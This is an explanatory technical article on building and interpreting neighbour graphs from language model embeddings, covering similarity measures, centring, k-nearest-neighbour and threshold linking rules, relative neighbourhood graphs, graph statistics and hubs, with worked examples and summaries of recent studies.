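# Neighbour graphs and paths between concepts in language model embedding spaces

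## Embeddings, similarity and neighbours

A neighbour graph of a language model is a network whose points are vectors from the model and whose links join vectors that are close together. A language model predicts text one piece at a time and represents each piece as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Nobody can read a vector's meaning directly, but researchers can measure how close two vectors are, link those that are close enough, and follow the links from one concept to another to see what lies between them.

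### Tokens and their vectors

A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, punctuation mark or line break. Developers fix a model's vocabulary of tokens before training. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, built graphs from six open models with vocabularies of 128,256 to 201,088 tokens. The strings "cat", "Cat" and "cats" can be three different tokens, each with its own vector.

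A language model first looks up each token's input embedding, a vector that is set in training and stays the same wherever the token occurs. In Hu's models, this vector has from 2,880 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* gives 12,288 for GPT-3, an older and larger model.

One fixed vector cannot adequately represent a word like "bank", which can mean a river bank or a bank account, an example used in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026). The model's layers distinguish these meanings. Each layer takes in the tokens' vectors and computes a new vector, called an activation, for every position in the text. A model with 36 layers therefore produces 36,000 activations for a text of 1,000 tokens. "Bank" has a single input embedding but gets a new set of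 activations each time it occurs. Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024) call input embeddings "base embeddings" in *Aligned at the Start*, and Guha (2026) calls the activations that leave each layer "latents" in *Representational Capacity*.

The model's output layer has another list of vectors, called unembedding vectors, with one for each token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model gives each token a score, which is the dot product h · u of the model's final activation h and the token's unembedding vector u. The dot product is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A last step turns the scores into probabilities.

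Some models use one list for both jobs, so that a token's input embedding is also its unembedding vector. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 do this, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 keep two lists. In models with two lists, a token's neighbours depend heavily on which list is used, so a claim about them is incomplete without specifying the list. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared each token's ten nearest neighbours in the two lists. The lists shared 36.6% of these neighbours in Qwen3-8B, 45.5% in a two-list version of OLMo-1B, and 61.1% in Pythia-2.8B. A shared list tends to resemble an unembedding list. The smaller Qwen3-4B, which has a shared list, had 71.0% of its neighbours in common with Qwen3-8B's unembedding vectors and 36.6% with Qwen3-8B's input embeddings.

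Researchers also build graphs from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which are directions that a separately trained network finds in a model's activations. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Why words used alike get similar vectors

Training consists of showing the model a stretch of text, comparing its predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and slightly adjusting every number in the model to make that token more probable. No step uses the meanings of words, but similarity arises anyway. Quanta Magazine illustrates this with the sentence "I hired a pet sitter to feed my", which "dog" or "cat" may complete but "chair" hardly can. To predict this, the final activation for the sentence must have a large dot product with the unembedding vectors of both "dog" and "cat", and a small one with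 that of "chair". The same is true for thousands of other sentences, and a model can satisfy all these conditions at once if "dog" and "cat" have similar vectors.

*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". It works best for words that can replace each other, like "purchase" and "buy", a pair that *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) discusses. But opposites also appear in similar contexts. "Hot" and "cold" fit many of the same gaps in sentences, and nothing in the argument so far would place them far apart merely because their meanings are opposed.

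Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, turns the argument into a theorem about the vectors that score the next token. Let d be the distance between the vectors of two tokens, and let H measure how much the contexts of the two tokens differ (the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if they occur in exactly the same contexts equally often and 1 if they have no context in common). Then

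√(1 − exp(−b²d²/8)) − r ≤ H ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²d²/8)) + r, where r = √(ε/p).

The constants b and B depend on how widely the model's context vectors spread in different directions, ε is the model's average prediction error, and p is the frequency of the rarer token. If r is small, H lies between two quantities that both grow with d, so two tokens must lie close together if their contexts are similar and apart if their contexts differ. In a simulation with 16 groups of artificial words, Wang found a rank correlation of 0.79 between the distance between two groups' vectors and the difference between their contexts.

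For a real vocabulary, the theorem is weaker than it looks. H never exceeds 1, so the bounds give no information once r reaches 1, which happens when the token's frequency falls to the size of the error. An average token in a vocabulary of 128,256 makes up about 0.000008 of the text, and no model of natural language is likely to have an error that small. Wang likewise concludes, in general terms, that distances between rare tokens need not reflect how similar their use is. Good prediction alone also does not determine the geometry. Multiplying the first number in every unembedding vector by ten and dividing the first number in every final activation by ten would leave every dot product, and so every prediction, unchanged, but it would change the distances and angles between tokens. The geometry therefore depends partly on the details of training, and what they favour is an empirical question.

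Training shapes input embeddings less directly, because they affect the prediction only through the layers. In *Probability Signature*, Yao and Xu (2025) worked out how training changes these embeddings in a simple network. The change to a token's vector depends on which answers follow the sequences that contain it and on which other tokens appear beside it. They tested this on small networks that learned to add, with each number from 11 to 20 treated as an arbitrary symbol for "add this much". Adding 11 leads to nearly the same range of answers as adding 12, and a rather different range from adding 20. The vectors fell into numerical order, with neighbouring numbers the most similar, although the networks had no information that the symbols were numbers. When Yao and Xu trained a model with the Qwen2.5 design on ordinary text, the same kind of statistics matched its embeddings, most clearly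 for the most similar pairs.

Groups can emerge in the same way. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a model on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Words for animals ended up on one side of the space and words for plants on the other, though the data contained neither label. The statistics behind such arrangements can be spread over many words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that the twelve months lie on a circle in word embeddings, and that the circle remained when they deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, because other words associated with the seasons were enough to produce it.

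### Cosine similarity, links and paths

Most of the studies measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Divide the dot product by the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The two-dimensional vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have a dot product of 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the vector (6, 8), which points the same way as u but is twice as long, has a similarity to u of exactly 1. The vector (−4, 3) is at a right angle to u, so its similarity to u is 0.

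In a space with thousands of dimensions, unlike in two, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Guha found that in many models the similarities of token pairs still cluster tightly around 0 after training, so a value of 0.3 may be remarkable, depending on the model. Guha used the average similarity over all pairs plus two standard deviations as a rough upper limit for unrelated tokens. This limit is 0.06 for DeepSeek R1, 0.40 for Gemma 2 9B, and 0.999 for Gemma 7B, where nearly all tokens point the same way. The same cosine can therefore be strong evidence of a relation in one model and no evidence in another.

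The nearest neighbour of a vector is the one most similar to it. In input embeddings, this is often just a spelling variant of the same word. Guha found clusters of such variants, with "Cat" and "cats" around "cat", and a more limited direct similarity between "cat" and "dog". Semantically related words may well be further down the list of neighbours than a newcomer would expect.

A graph is a set of points with links between some of them. In a neighbour graph, the points are embeddings (or activations, or features), and researchers link pairs that are close enough under a stated rule. For example, they may link every pair whose cosine similarity is above a threshold, or link each point to its k nearest neighbours. A path is a chain of links from one point to another, and its length is either the number of links or the sum of the weights the researcher assigns to them. Two points with no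 path between them lie in separate clusters.

If four vectors lie in a plane at angles of 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, each adjacent pair has a cosine similarity of 0.87. A rule that links pairs with a similarity above 0.8 therefore joins the vectors into a chain. Three links connect the first vector to the last, although the similarity between those two is 0. Paths are interesting because they can connect concepts that no direct comparison would relate. However, the concepts at the two ends of a path may be unrelated even if every link joins similar concepts.

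### What the method promises, and three claims it might support

Neighbour graphs are attractive because researchers can build them without labels and without deciding beforehand what to look for. The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the activations. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, warn that methods which train on a hypothesis risk finding the researcher's hypothesis instead of the model's own representations. Khatir and colleagues searched graphs of input embeddings for densely linked communities without fixing the number of communities in advance, and found separate ones for years, percentages and sums of money. A graph may therefore show relations that nobody thought to test for, but researchers still choose the vectors, the measure of similarity and the rule for links, and they interpret and name the clusters afterwards.

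What would such a graph, or a path in it, establish? It might be taken to support any of three claims, and they need increasingly demanding evidence:

1. The vectors have a structure.
2. The structure matches relations between concepts.
3. The model uses the structure when it produces output.

A graph shows structure only if it differs from one produced by chance. Hu compared the six models' graphs with graphs of random vectors, matching the average and overall spread of the vectors and the number of links. The largest cluster held 17–55% of the tokens in the random graphs but only 2–13% in the real ones, so the real tokens are split into many more separate groups. Links were about as unevenly distributed over the tokens in the random graphs as in the real ones, so that unevenness is not evidence of learning. Agreement between models is another kind of evidence. *Shared Global and Local Geometry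 of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that most tokens can be rebuilt as a weighted sum of their nearest neighbours, with similar weights in different models.

To show that the structure matches relations between concepts, a researcher also needs a standard from outside the model and a test of how well a wrong answer would score. Cowley and colleagues had both in a study that did not use a graph. They averaged activations in the model gemma-2-2b-it to make a vector for each of 18 words for states of water, from "ice" to "boiling water", and for each degree Celsius. They then tested whether the differences among the water words were arranged like the differences among the corresponding temperatures. The rank correlation between the two arrangements was 0.62. With the labels shuffled at random, it averaged 0.31, half as high, and 95% of shuffles stayed below about 0.41, so the match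 is unlikely to be due to chance.

A model's embeddings can contain structure that the model does not use. Harding (2023), as described in *Representation in large language models* (2025), counts a pattern of activations as a representation only if it carries information about something and the system uses that information for its task. Most philosophers who ground representation in structural resemblance add a similar condition. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the consensus is that the system has to exploit the resemblance in a way that explains its success. Interpretability researchers have reached the same view from practice. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) states that structured information in an activation does not by itself show that the model performs the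 task with it. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can change the vectors and observe the effect on the output.

Hu edited the input embeddings of Qwen3-8B. One edit turned every vector about eight degrees away from its neighbours, which deleted 92% of the links in the graph. Another turned every vector by the same angle in a random direction and deleted 9%. The model stayed fluent after both edits, and on two prompts the resulting texts were indistinguishable in repetition and the other properties that Hu measured. Two prompts are a small sample, but the result suggests that the model does not depend on the deleted links. The experiment does not show whether the model depends on the positions of the vectors, because a turn of eight degrees barely changes them.

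The answer may also differ by layer. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that in later layers the angles between activations come to follow the similarity of the model's next-token predictions, and that changing activations along this geometry selectively controls which token the model predicts. A model could also rely on an arrangement that matches no human concept. In that case, a graph that readers found meaningless would be closer to the mechanism than one they found easy to interpret.

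## How a neighbour graph is built

To build a neighbour graph, a researcher chooses the points, prepares their vectors, picks a distance measure, searches for each point's neighbours and applies a rule to decide which of those neighbours to link. Every step affects the result, and the same vectors can form one connected network or thousands of fragments depending on these choices.

In an invented example, six words have vectors of length 1 in a plane, at these angles: quail 0°, duck 10°, chicken 35°, broth 62°, soup 70° and bowl 100°. The angle between two words is the difference between their listed angles, so duck and chicken are 25° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.91. Word vectors in a real model do not lie along an arc, but the same rules apply.

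### Choosing the points

Many of a model's tokens, including punctuation, word fragments and duplicates, are unsuitable as points in a graph of concepts. *From the New World of Word Embeddings* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "man", which is one token as a separate word and another at the end of "policeman".

Such tokens can dominate a graph. In all six of Hu's models, at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the most links contain no letter or digit. They are mostly closing brackets, semicolons and quotation marks fused with line breaks. Between 26% and 42% of all links join tokens that differ only in capitalisation or surrounding spaces. *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that the five nearest neighbours of "run" in DeepSeek-V3-Base are all versions of "run". A path through such a graph may include several steps that only change a token's spelling.

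Hu tried two remedies. The first keeps only tokens that contain a letter, and the second merges all versions of a word into one point that inherits their links. The largest cluster then held 1.9–8.7% of the tokens with letters, or 2.9–11.9% of the merged points, so the vocabulary still splits into many clusters. Neither remedy removes fragments such as "itution". Filtering with a dictionary does, but a word that the model splits into several tokens has no single token vector, so a researcher has to average the vectors of its pieces or use activations instead.

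### Centring and normalising

A model's vectors often share a large component, so they point partly in the same direction. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that GPT-2's unembedding vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.518 with their mean. Activations also share a large component. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged GPT-2's activations for each token and then took the mean of these averages. In the last layer, this mean has a length of 379, and a typical token is only about 0.3 times that distance from it. As a result, even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity.

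The shift probably has little to do with meaning. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites work that traces it to Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting a model's numbers during training. Researchers therefore often centre the vectors, which means subtracting the mean vector from each, and then normalise them by dividing each by its length:

u_i = (x_i − m) / ‖x_i − m‖, where m is the mean of all the x_i.

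Centring can change which words are neighbours. The mean of the six example vectors points to about 46 degrees, between chicken and broth. Subtracting it leaves these two words with short vectors that point in widely separated directions. The cosine similarity of chicken and broth falls from 0.89 to −0.41, and chicken's two nearest neighbours become duck and quail instead of duck and broth. The mean depends on which points are in the set, so filtering has to come before centring. From here on, the six angles stand for vectors already centred by subtracting the mean of a large vocabulary that includes the six words.

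Centring matters more for some models than for others. *Kronecker Embeddings* gives average cosine similarities between uncentred input embeddings of 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3-Base and 0.45 for the small model SmolLM2-135M. The length of the mean vector alone is a poor measure of how much centring matters. GPT-OSS-120B has by far the longest mean vector of the six models tested, but its average similarity is only 0.05, presumably because its individual vectors are long too.

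A low average similarity after centring is not evidence that a model separates its concepts well. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K centred vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine similarity over all pairs is exactly −1/(K − 1), however the vectors are arranged. For a whole vocabulary, this is practically 0.

### Choosing a distance

Centring does not help if a few directions hold much of the remaining variation, because large numbers in those directions dominate the dot product. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 similarity measures on 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, and checked how well each measure ordered sentence pairs by their labelled similarity. In ten models, no single dimension held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative beat cosine similarity by only 0.001 in rank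 correlation. In the other nine, mostly plain language models, the difference was 0.055. The measures that did better than cosine similarity there compare the rank order of the numbers in two vectors, or add up absolute differences, so a few large numbers count for less. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine similarity recovered most of what it had lost. The tests used sentences, not single tokens, but the share of variance in the largest dimension is easy to check before building any graph.

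The choice between cosine similarity and ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance matters less than it seems. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is

‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v)),

so the pair with the higher similarity is always the pair with the smaller distance. As Bouhsine (2026) notes in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, both measures then give every point the same list of neighbours. They differ when vectors keep their original lengths. Trost and Klakow (2017), in *Parameter Free Hierarchical Graph-Based Clustering for Analyzing Continuous Word Embeddings*, used Euclidean distance on such vectors from word2vec, an older program that learns one vector per word. A word's nearest neighbour nearly always lay closer to the origin than the word itself. In one cluster, "falling", "Falling", "Plummeting" and "Plunging" formed a chain in order of increasing length. Links in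 such a graph partly reflect the lengths of the vectors, which cosine similarity ignores.

Normalising embeddings after training does not make the angles between them reliable, because the angles already depend on whatever scaling the training happened to produce. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that learned embeddings can have arbitrary cosine similarities even when their dot products are fixed, because they can be rescaled in the same way that leaves a language model's predictions unchanged. Bouhsine accepts this result but objects to the general warning against cosine similarity, because embeddings cannot be rescaled this way if training keeps them at length 1, as it does in many sentence-embedding models. Token vectors in language models usually have no such constraint, so Bouhsine's defence does not cover most of the graphs discussed here.

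Many programs use the "cosine distance" 1 − cos(u, v). It gives the same neighbours as the angle, and so the same links, but it can make an indirect route shorter than the direct one. The cosine distance from quail to chicken is 0.18 directly but only 0.11 through duck, whereas the angle is 35 degrees either way. The choice of measure therefore affects any path length computed as a sum of weights.

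### Finding the neighbours

Exact search compares every pair of points, and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has 8.2 billion pairs. With 4,096 numbers per vector, the dot products take about 34 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds or minutes. Memory is often the bigger constraint. Storing every similarity at four bytes each would take 33 gigabytes, so programs usually work through the vocabulary in blocks and keep only the links they need.

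Comparing every pair of points takes time that grows with the square of the number of points. Trost and Klakow's 3 million word vectors form about 4.5 trillion pairs. Some exact methods take time that grows only as n log n for n points, but they work less well in spaces with many dimensions, where Trost and Klakow expect approximate search to be much more efficient.

Khatir and colleagues used nearest-neighbour descent, an approximate method that starts with a rough guess at each point's neighbours and then repeatedly tests the neighbours of those neighbours, which are likely to be close as well. This avoids most comparisons but can miss a true neighbour, and the missing link may be the only one between two parts of the graph. An exact search for a few hundred randomly chosen tokens takes little computation and can be used to estimate how many neighbours the method misses.

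### Linking each point to its nearest neighbours

The simplest rule links each point to its single nearest neighbour. These are the two nearest neighbours of every word in the example:

| Word | Nearest | Second nearest |
|---|---|---|
| quail | duck (10°) | chicken (35°) |
| duck | quail (10°) | chicken (25°) |
| chicken | duck (25°) | broth (27°) |
| broth | soup (8°) | chicken (27°) |
| soup | broth (8°) | bowl (30°) |
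| bowl | soup (30°) | broth (38°) |

With k = 1 the graph has four links and splits into {quail, duck, chicken} and {broth, soup, bowl}. Each group contains exactly one pair of words that are each other's nearest neighbour, quail and duck in one and broth and soup in the other. The same is true of every group in any k = 1 graph without tied distances. A path that goes from each point to its nearest neighbour takes shorter and shorter steps until it reaches such a pair.

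Trost and Klakow applied this rule to their 3 million words and obtained 99,884 clusters with an average of 30 words. One held family words such as "grandsons" and "stepdaughters", and in another "skyrockets" was close to "drops". The rule has no number to tune, but it leaves no path from one cluster to another. Trost and Klakow therefore replaced each cluster with a single point and linked those points in the same way, repeating this until one cluster was left at the sixth level. The groups can also be fragile. If chicken moved two degrees towards broth, broth would become its nearest neighbour and chicken would change groups.

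*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) describes two versions of the rule for larger k. Let N(a) be the set of the k nearest neighbours of a. The one-sided rule links a and b if b is in N(a) or a is in N(b). The mutual rule links them only if both are true. With k = 2, the one-sided rule gives seven links in the example, and chicken–broth joins the two groups into one graph. The mutual rule gives five links, which form a chain: quail, duck, chicken, broth, soup, bowl. It drops quail–chicken because chicken is in N(quail) but quail is not in N(chicken), and it drops broth–bowl for the same reason.

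Every point has at least k links under the one-sided rule and at most k under the mutual rule (*Laplacian Matrix for Dimensionality Reduction and Clustering*, 2019). The two rules' results can differ far more in real data than in the example, because some points, called hubs, are on a great many points' neighbour lists, and neighbour relations can be very lopsided. In one set of word vectors, Cuba Gyllensten and Sahlgren found that "informations" is the nearest neighbour of "information", while "information" is only the 1,829th neighbour of "informations" (*Navigating the Semantic Horizon using Relative Neighborhood Graphs*, 2015). The one-sided rule therefore links this pair at any k, while the mutual rule links it only if k is at least 1,829.

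Von Luxburg compared the rules on simulated clusters of different densities. The one-sided rule can connect a sparse region to a dense one, while the mutual rule tends to keep them apart. Von Luxburg recommends the one-sided rule as a first choice, and a considerably larger k for anyone who prefers the mutual rule. But the one-sided rule has a serious drawback for research on concepts, because it links every token to its k nearest neighbours even when none of them is close. Linked tokens may therefore not be closely related.

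### Thresholds and the demand for a connected graph

A threshold rule links every pair of tokens whose similarity is above a chosen cutoff. A link therefore means the same thing everywhere in the graph, and a token without close relatives has no links. In the example, a cutoff of 0.88, or about 28 degrees, gives four links, which join five of the words in a chain from quail to soup and leave bowl without links. The single-nearest-neighbour rule also gives four links and two groups, but the groups are different.

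No single cutoff suits regions of different density, and Hu states that none is correct in advance. Hu chose cutoffs close to the point where tokens average one link, which is where a large cluster first appears in a random graph. At that point, the largest cluster in each of the six models held only 0.6–5% of the tokens. It reached half the vocabulary only when tokens averaged 6 to 11 links, compared with 1.4 in a random graph. Choosing a cutoff this way is reproducible, but an average of one link does not mark a comparable change in the token graphs.

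Liu and colleagues instead added links from strongest to weakest until the graph was connected. In the example, the order is broth–soup, quail–duck, duck–chicken, chicken–broth and soup–bowl, and the fifth link connects the graph. This gives the same graph as a threshold of 30 degrees. In general, the smallest threshold that connects a graph equals the length of the longest link in its minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the least total length.

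The most isolated point therefore decides the threshold for all the others. If bowl were at 135 degrees, the graph would not be connected below 65 degrees, and at that threshold nine of the ten pairs among the other five words would also be linked. Quail and broth, for example, would be neighbours because bowl is far from soup. Liu and colleagues' cutoffs were correspondingly low, at cosine similarities of 0.095 and 0.147 for two sizes of the Llama 2 model, and tokens had 64 links on average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 in Hu's graphs. Both studies used input embeddings, but Hu's came from other models and were not centred, and the links in the two sets of graphs represent very different degrees of closeness.

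A less sensitive option is to set the threshold to the average distance between a point and its kth nearest neighbour, as *Construction of the similarity matrix for the spectral clustering method* (2019) did in its experiments. With k = 2, the threshold is about 30 degrees in the original example, just enough to connect the graph. With bowl at 135 degrees, the threshold is 37 degrees, so bowl has no neighbours and the rest of the graph stays sparse.

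In *Incremental Graph Construction Enables Robust Spectral Clustering of Texts*, Pranjić, Koloski and colleagues (2026) compared how many links a connected graph needs under the two main rules, using vectors of 7,532 messages from online discussion groups. The one-sided rule gave 1,505 separate components at k = 1, 49 at k = 2, 6 at k = 3, 2 at k = 4 and 1 at k = 5. A theoretical guarantee they cite would require a k of about 47. At k = 5 the graph had about 28,600 links, counting each pair once. The threshold rule connected the graph only at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.23 or lower, and at 0.23 the graph had just over a million links.

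They also propose a rule that always produces a connected graph. It adds the points one at a time and links each to its k nearest among those already present. This worked well for clustering documents when k was small, but it is risky for tracing paths between concepts because the order of the points can create meaningless links. If bowl came first and quail second, the rule would link them even though they are 100 degrees apart, since quail would have nothing else to link to. Any rule that guarantees a connected graph also guarantees a path between any two concepts, so the existence of a path is then no evidence that they are related.

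### Relative neighbours and the two meanings of "suit"

A ranked list of neighbours shows how far each word is from the starting word but not how the listed words relate to each other. Cuba Gyllensten and Sahlgren illustrate this with "suit", which can mean a piece of clothing or a legal case. They used vectors computed from counts of which words occur close together in Wikipedia. The nine nearest neighbours of "suit" all related to clothing, starting with "suits", "dress" and "jacket", and the tenth was "lawsuit". A list of nine neighbours would have missed the legal meaning, and the list of ten doesn't show that "lawsuit" and "pants" relate to different meanings of "suit".

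Their alternative is the relative neighbourhood graph. It links a and c if no third point b is closer to both of them than they are to each other:

d(a, c) ≤ max(d(a, b), d(b, c)) for every other point b.

In the example, quail and chicken are 35 degrees apart, and duck is closer than that to both, so quail and chicken get no link. The same test removes every pair with another word between them on the arc and leaves the chain of five links. No k or cutoff is necessary. The full graph is always connected, because it contains the minimum spanning tree. If some b were closer to both ends of a link in that tree than the ends are to each other, a shorter link could replace it, and the tree would not be minimal.

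For "suit", the test keeps "suits", "dress" and "lawsuit" and drops the seven words ranked between "dress" and "lawsuit". Each of those seven is dropped because some other word is closer to both it and "suit" than the two are to each other. No such word exists for "suit" and "lawsuit", so the legal meaning gets its own branch. "Heart" has only two relative neighbours among its 100 nearest words, "cardiac" and "soul", and medical words such as "coronary" and "pulmonary" come after "cardiac" on the same branch.

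Some branches do not correspond to meanings. The next relative neighbours of "suit" are "dinosaur", "costly" and "option", at ranks 53, 60 and 76. A distant word can pass the test because it has no close neighbours that could lie between it and "suit". The results also depend on the vectors. With GloVe, another method for learning word vectors, the relative neighbours include "mobile" and "gundam", from the Japanese series *Mobile Suit Gundam*, and "trump", from card games. With word2vec's method, they are only "suits" and "lawsuit".

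Testing all pairs against all third points takes a number of steps proportional to n³, about 2 × 10¹⁵ for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Cuba Gyllensten and Sahlgren therefore tested only the 1,000 nearest neighbours of each word they examined. If c is on a's list of neighbours, any b that rules out a link between them is also on the list, because b must be closer to a than c is. The results are therefore exact for every word on the list, and the search misses only relative neighbours beyond the nearest 1,000.

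These examples come from older word vectors. In a language model's input embeddings, spelling variants could remove direct links between different words. For example, "Suit" may be closer to both "suit" and "dress" than those two are to each other, in which case "suit" and "dress" would not be linked. Merging variants is therefore probably even more important under this rule than under the others.

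### Weights

The links may also carry weights. Khatir and colleagues gave the link from a point to a neighbour at distance d the weight

w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ),

where ρ is the distance from the point to its nearest neighbour, and σ is set separately for each point so that its k weights add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. This stops dense regions from dominating the graph, but it also hides the difference between a close pair and a merely closest pair.

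The graph still depends on k when its edges are weighted. Khatir and colleagues searched for communities, then repeatedly searched within them using smaller values of k. For Llama-3 they found 7 communities at k = 100, 844 at k = 50 and 32,535 at k = 6. Communities found at small k tended to contain different forms of the same word, while those found at larger k were broad classes such as names. These figures do not establish a single correct number of concepts, and a result that appears at only one value of k is suspect.

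### Measuring the finished graph

Four measures describe most of what researchers report about such graphs. In the example they take these values with k = 2:

| Word | Degree (one-sided) | Clustering (one-sided) | Betweenness (one-sided) | Betweenness (mutual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quail | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| duck | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| chicken | 3 | 1/3 | 6 | 6 |
| broth | 3 | 1/3 | 6 | 6 |
| soup | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
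| bowl | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The degree of a point is its number of links. The degrees in the one-sided graph add up to 14, twice the number of links, because each link has two ends.

A connected component is a set of points that are connected to each other by paths but not to any point outside the set. The graph has two components at k = 1 and one at k = 2. Adding or removing a single link can change the number of components. Without the chicken–broth link, the graph at k = 2 would again have two.

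The clustering coefficient of a point is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked. Chicken's neighbours are quail, duck and broth. Only one of the three possible pairs, quail–duck, is linked, so chicken's coefficient is 1/3. The average over the six words is 0.78. A second version, for the whole graph, divides three times the number of triangles by the number of pairs of links that meet at a point, which gives 3 × 2/10 = 0.6. Studies use both versions, so a comparison needs to specify which. Both are 0 in the mutual graph, which is a chain built from the same vectors. A high clustering coefficient may therefore result more from the linking rule than from the model.

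A point's betweenness is the number of pairs of other points whose shortest path runs through it. If a pair has several equally short paths, it counts as the fraction of them that run through the point. Chicken has a betweenness of 6 in the one-sided graph, because every path from quail or duck to broth, soup or bowl runs through it. Duck has a betweenness of 0 in the one-sided graph but 4 in the mutual graph, where quail is linked only to duck. A point with high betweenness can be a concept that connects two topics, as chicken connects birds and cooking, but if the vocabulary is unfiltered, it can just as easily be a punctuation mark such as a semicolon.

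## Hubs, word frequency and unstable neighbours

A link can join two tokens that have nothing in common if one of them is a hub, a point that appears on very many neighbour lists. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) explains that hubs arise from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

### From many dimensions to hubs

The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. When many independent terms are added, large and small ones average out, so all pairs are almost the same distance apart. For vectors of m random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average distance is about √(2m), while the standard deviation of the distances stays close to 1 as m grows. With 4,096 numbers, the average is 90.5 and nearly all distances lie between 87 and 94. Cosine similarities also cluster around 0, with a standard deviation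 of about 1/√m, or 0.016 for 4,096 numbers. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) simulated seven kinds of random numbers and found that, once standardised, they all behaved almost alike from about 100 dimensions upwards.

Every point still has a nearest neighbour, but it is hardly nearer than the rest, so a small difference in distance decides which point it is. Points near the mean are, on average, slightly closer to all the other points. In the same 4,096 dimensions, a typical vector lies 64 from the mean. A vector 62.6 from the mean, two standard deviations less, is on average about 1 closer to the other points than a typical vector is. That is as much as the standard deviation of the distances between points, so this vector appears on a great many neighbour lists. In two or three dimensions, central points are also closer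 to the others on average, but this hardly matters because most points have neighbours right beside them.

The k-occurrence of a point x, written N_k(x), is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Its average is always k, so very high counts for some points mean low counts for others. In the six-word example with k = 2, quail and bowl have a k-occurrence of 1, duck and soup 2, and chicken and broth 3. The usual measure of hubs in a whole set of n points is the skewness of these counts,

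skewness = (1/n) Σ ((N_k(x_i) − k) / s)³,

where s is their standard deviation. It is 0 for the six words, whose counts are symmetric around 2, and a few very high counts make it large.

Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 random vectors from a normal distribution and set k to 5. The skewness of k-occurrence was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. The rank correlation between a point's k-occurrence and its distance from the mean went from −0.05 in 3 dimensions to −0.87 in 100. Cosine distance produced no hubs on the same data, presumably because the mean lay at the origin and no direction was more central than another. Real data sets form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the centre of their own cluster. Across 50 real data sets, skewness correlated more strongly with the estimated number of dimensions the data effectively use (0.80) than with the total number of dimensions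 in the vectors (0.62).

### Hubs in five language models

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They used 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of Bookcorpus, WikiText-103 and Pile10k. They set k to 10 and called a point a hub if its k-occurrence was at least 100.

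Nielsen and colleagues studied the comparison a model makes between a passage and a token when it predicts the next token. They treated 1 − p as the distance between the two, where p is the probability the model gives the token. A passage's ten nearest neighbours are then the ten most probable next tokens. They proved that this distance does not concentrate as dimensions increase, unless the model gives all tokens the same probability. Over a vocabulary of v tokens, the average of 1 − p is always 1 − 1/v, and the variance of 1 − p is zero only if every p equals 1/v.

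Each of the 15 combinations of model and text collection still had 493 to 547 hubs, with a skewness of 41 to 90. The biggest hub was among the ten most probable tokens for 23% to 39% of the passages. These hubs are frequent tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break. Their k-occurrence had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.79 with their frequency in the collection the passages came from. For Pythia on Pile10k, the correlation was 0.71 with frequencies from Pile10k but only 0.25 with frequencies from Bookcorpus, so the model's most common predictions depend on the kind of text.

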